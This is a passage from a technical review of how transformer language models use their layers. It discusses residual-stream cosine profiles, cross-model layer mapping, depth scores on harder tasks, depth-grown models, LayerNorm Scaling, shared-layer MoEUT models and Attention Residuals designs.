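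Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same exponent. They also allow that layers may form groups with different functions, with averaging only within each group. In one experiment, they gave Pythia-12b the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the embeddings of the landmark's name, and then restored one hidden state at a time. Restoring states in either of two separate groups of layers helped the model recover "Seattle". The earlier group seemed to combine the pieces of the name, and the later one to extract the city.

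### Is a deeper model a stretched shallow one?

If a deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers, each layer has less to do. Csordás and colleagues tested this by training linear maps from every layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of the 48-layer Qwen2.5 14B. They measured the error relative to the length of the state they were trying to predict:

```
error = | h_large − map(h_small) | / | h_large |
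```

Layers of the larger model were predicted best from layers at roughly the same relative depth in the smaller one. Layer 14 of the smaller model, for instance, would correspond to about layer 24 of the larger one. This suggests that the larger model does not perform kinds of computation that the smaller one lacks, since some of its layers should then be hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model.

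This result comes from a single pair of models. It fits the inverse law for turning angles, but it doesn't distinguish smooth steps from averaging within groups of layers, because both would stretch with depth.

The maps also predict whole hidden states rather than what each layer adds to them, so a new computation that adds a small vector to a much larger hidden state would barely raise the error. Predicting what each layer of the larger model adds would be a more sensitive test. Both models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the next one, so we would expect their first layers to match, and their last layers too, even if the models worked differently in between.

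### Do harder tasks use more layers?

The late layers might change little on average because the model needs them only for difficult inputs. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

```
depth score = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l
```

Here *e* is the effect that skipping layer *l* has on the computation at later tokens. The score rises if the model relies more on late layers. It did not rise with difficulty for contest maths problems or for questions that require combining different numbers of facts. Each difficulty level had 20 examples.

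Further training Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic increased the measured depth considerably, but on individual problems the change was mostly confined to the last one or two tokens before the answer.

Hu and colleagues also found no consistent shift with either the cosine's change of sign or the logit lens. Models trained on the long written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 did not use a larger share of their layers than the models they came from. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models reason better because they write more steps rather than compute more within each token.

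Curth and colleagues did find some adjustment on puzzles about family relations, which have a single-token answer and a known number of steps. In several larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed plausible answers several layers earlier for short chains of relations than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference.

They also tracked how information moved between tokens. They changed one relationship in a story, such as "brother" to "uncle", and copied the hidden state of the original word back in at one layer. If this no longer restores the original answer, information from the changed word has already moved to later tokens. This happened at earlier layers in longer chains, so the models used more of their layers to combine information. Averaged over all tokens, relative contribution was only slightly higher for longer chains in some middle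 and late layers, and it was not higher at the final token, where the model gives its answer.

The adjustment was much clearer after training on the puzzles. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models either with LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to existing weights (here only in attention), or by updating every weight. Both kinds of model used more layers to combine information in longer chains, but only those with every weight updated also reached the answer later for harder puzzles.

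The fully trained GPT-2 Large could no longer model ordinary language. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 15.6 to over 1,000, while the LoRA version's stayed at 15.7. The fully trained models also did worse on chains longer than those in training, possibly because they had no spare layers left. One reason why pretrained models adapt their depth so little may be that many of their layers are already used for general language modelling.

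Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies averaged. Csordás and colleagues and Hu and colleagues averaged over many tokens, most of which may be easy even in a hard problem. A model could use more depth for some tokens than for others, as Gupta and colleagues found for function words and nouns, without visibly changing the average for a whole task.

### Same architecture, different profile

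Changing only how a model is trained can make its late layers matter more. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models that started with four layers and repeatedly gained four more, copied from the middle of the network. The finished models had the same pre-norm architecture as a model trained at full depth from the start.

With 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy on a reasoning task by layer 18. The grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer, and their depth scores were higher. They also solved 16% and 19% of maths word problems, compared with 14% for the ordinary model, although their loss on ordinary text was almost the same.

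Kapl and colleagues measured residual cosine similarity only for attention. It was fairly flat in the ordinary model, but in one type of grown model it followed a four-layer cycle through the middle of the network, starting each block near zero or slightly negative and ending it slightly positive. Relative contribution also rose within each block. If Csordás and colleagues' reading of the sign is right, the model repeated the erasing and strengthening of features in every block. Grown models accumulate contributions in a pre-norm stream just as ordinary models do, so accumulation evidently doesn't force the profile into a single decline.

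### Scaling the normalisation

Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling to address the curse of depth. It multiplies the normalised input of layer *l* by 1/√*l*. In a 130-million-parameter model, this kept the variance of the residual stream much lower. Models with up to 7 billion parameters had a lower loss with it than with other normalisation and scaling methods.

*IMU-1* (2026), a training recipe for small models, includes the method and describes it as giving deeper layers a proportional impact. At the start of training, though, it should reduce their relative impact. If a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, layer *k* writes a vector of length 1/√*k*. If these vectors are at right angles to each other, the squared length of the stream after 80 layers is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/80, or about 5. The next layer's contribution is then 0.05 times the length of the stream, compared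 with 0.11 without scaling. Any benefit to late layers must therefore come from what they learn during training.

Kapl and colleagues tested LayerNorm Scaling and found no such benefit. Models with the scaling had a lower depth score than ordinary ones, and their predictions settled earlier. Their loss was slightly lower with 360 million parameters (2.16 compared with 2.18) and slightly higher with 1.7 billion (1.97 compared with 1.96). The larger model with scaling did better than the ordinary one on artificial reasoning tasks but worse on maths word problems.

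*LayerRoPE* (2026) compares several designs at up to 512 layers, using the best learning rate for each. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers. Ordinary pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers, and post-norm training failed at 192 layers and above. The paper's own method, which widens the residual stream instead of damping it, kept improving until nearly 512 layers. These results are about loss, so they don't show whether the late layers changed the representation more, or whether they erased or strengthened features.

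### Reusing layers

In a Universal Transformer, the hidden state passes through the same layers repeatedly, so a computation learned for an early step is also available later. Csordás and colleagues tested a version called MoEUT, in which the shared layers select among several sets of weights. They trained a MoEUT and a standard transformer, each with 244 million parameters, from scratch on arithmetic problems.

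In residual replacement tests on four examples, MoEUT used more of its depth than the standard transformer, and its use of depth varied more with the problem. Both kinds of model used more layers when they were trained to predict only the answer, not the question. On longer multiplication and division problems, training only on the answer raised MoEUT's accuracy from 36% to 63% and the standard transformer's from 41% to 48%.

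So the training objective matters as well as the architecture. But residual replacement doesn't measure how much each layer changes a token's state. Csordás and colleagues didn't report the cosine profile of MoEUT, so it's unknown whether shared layers also alternate between erasing and strengthening features.

### Replacing the plain sum

Some recent designs change the residual path itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, let each layer choose how much of every earlier output it reads. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes the input of layer *l* as

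```
input_l = α_0 v_0 + α_1 v_1 + … + α_(l−1) v_(l−1)

α_i  =  softmax over i of ( q_l · Norm(v_i) )
```

where *v*₀ is the embedding, the other *v* are the contributions of earlier layers, and *q* is a learned vector for the layer that reads them. The weights α are positive and add up to 1, so the input no longer grows just because there are more terms. Normalising each *v* before the comparison prevents a long contribution from winning merely by its length.

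According to *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), *q* starts at zero, so all the weights are equal and the input is the average of the earlier vectors. This average differs only in scale from the sum used in a pre-norm model, and the layer normalises its input, so training starts from practically the same computation. The two models diverge as the layers learn to weight some earlier outputs more heavily than others.

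Storing every contribution takes a lot of memory. To use less, a model can add up the contributions within each block of layers, as in an ordinary residual stream, and select only between blocks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters that uses blocks of four transformer layers, or eight sublayers.

Chen and colleagues trained a 48-billion-parameter model with this block design on 1.4 trillion tokens. The lengths of the layers' outputs and the gradients were more uniform across depth than in the ordinary design, and the model did better on all the tasks they tested. We would expect more uniform lengths if late layers no longer needed larger outputs to affect a growing sum. But the lengths don't measure similarity or erasure, because they contain no information about direction.

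Erasure would also need a new definition in such a model. With Attention Residuals, a later layer can exclude an earlier contribution from its input by giving it a weight near zero instead of writing its negative, and another layer can still read that contribution in full. If the negative phase mainly clears space, opposition between contributions should weaken once layers can exclude them this way. The opposition should persist if its main purpose is to correct mistakes, because positive weights can't subtract the wrong part of a useful contribution. Training two otherwise identical models, one with Attention Residuals and one without, and comparing the cosines between layers' contributions in each would help distinguish these explanations.
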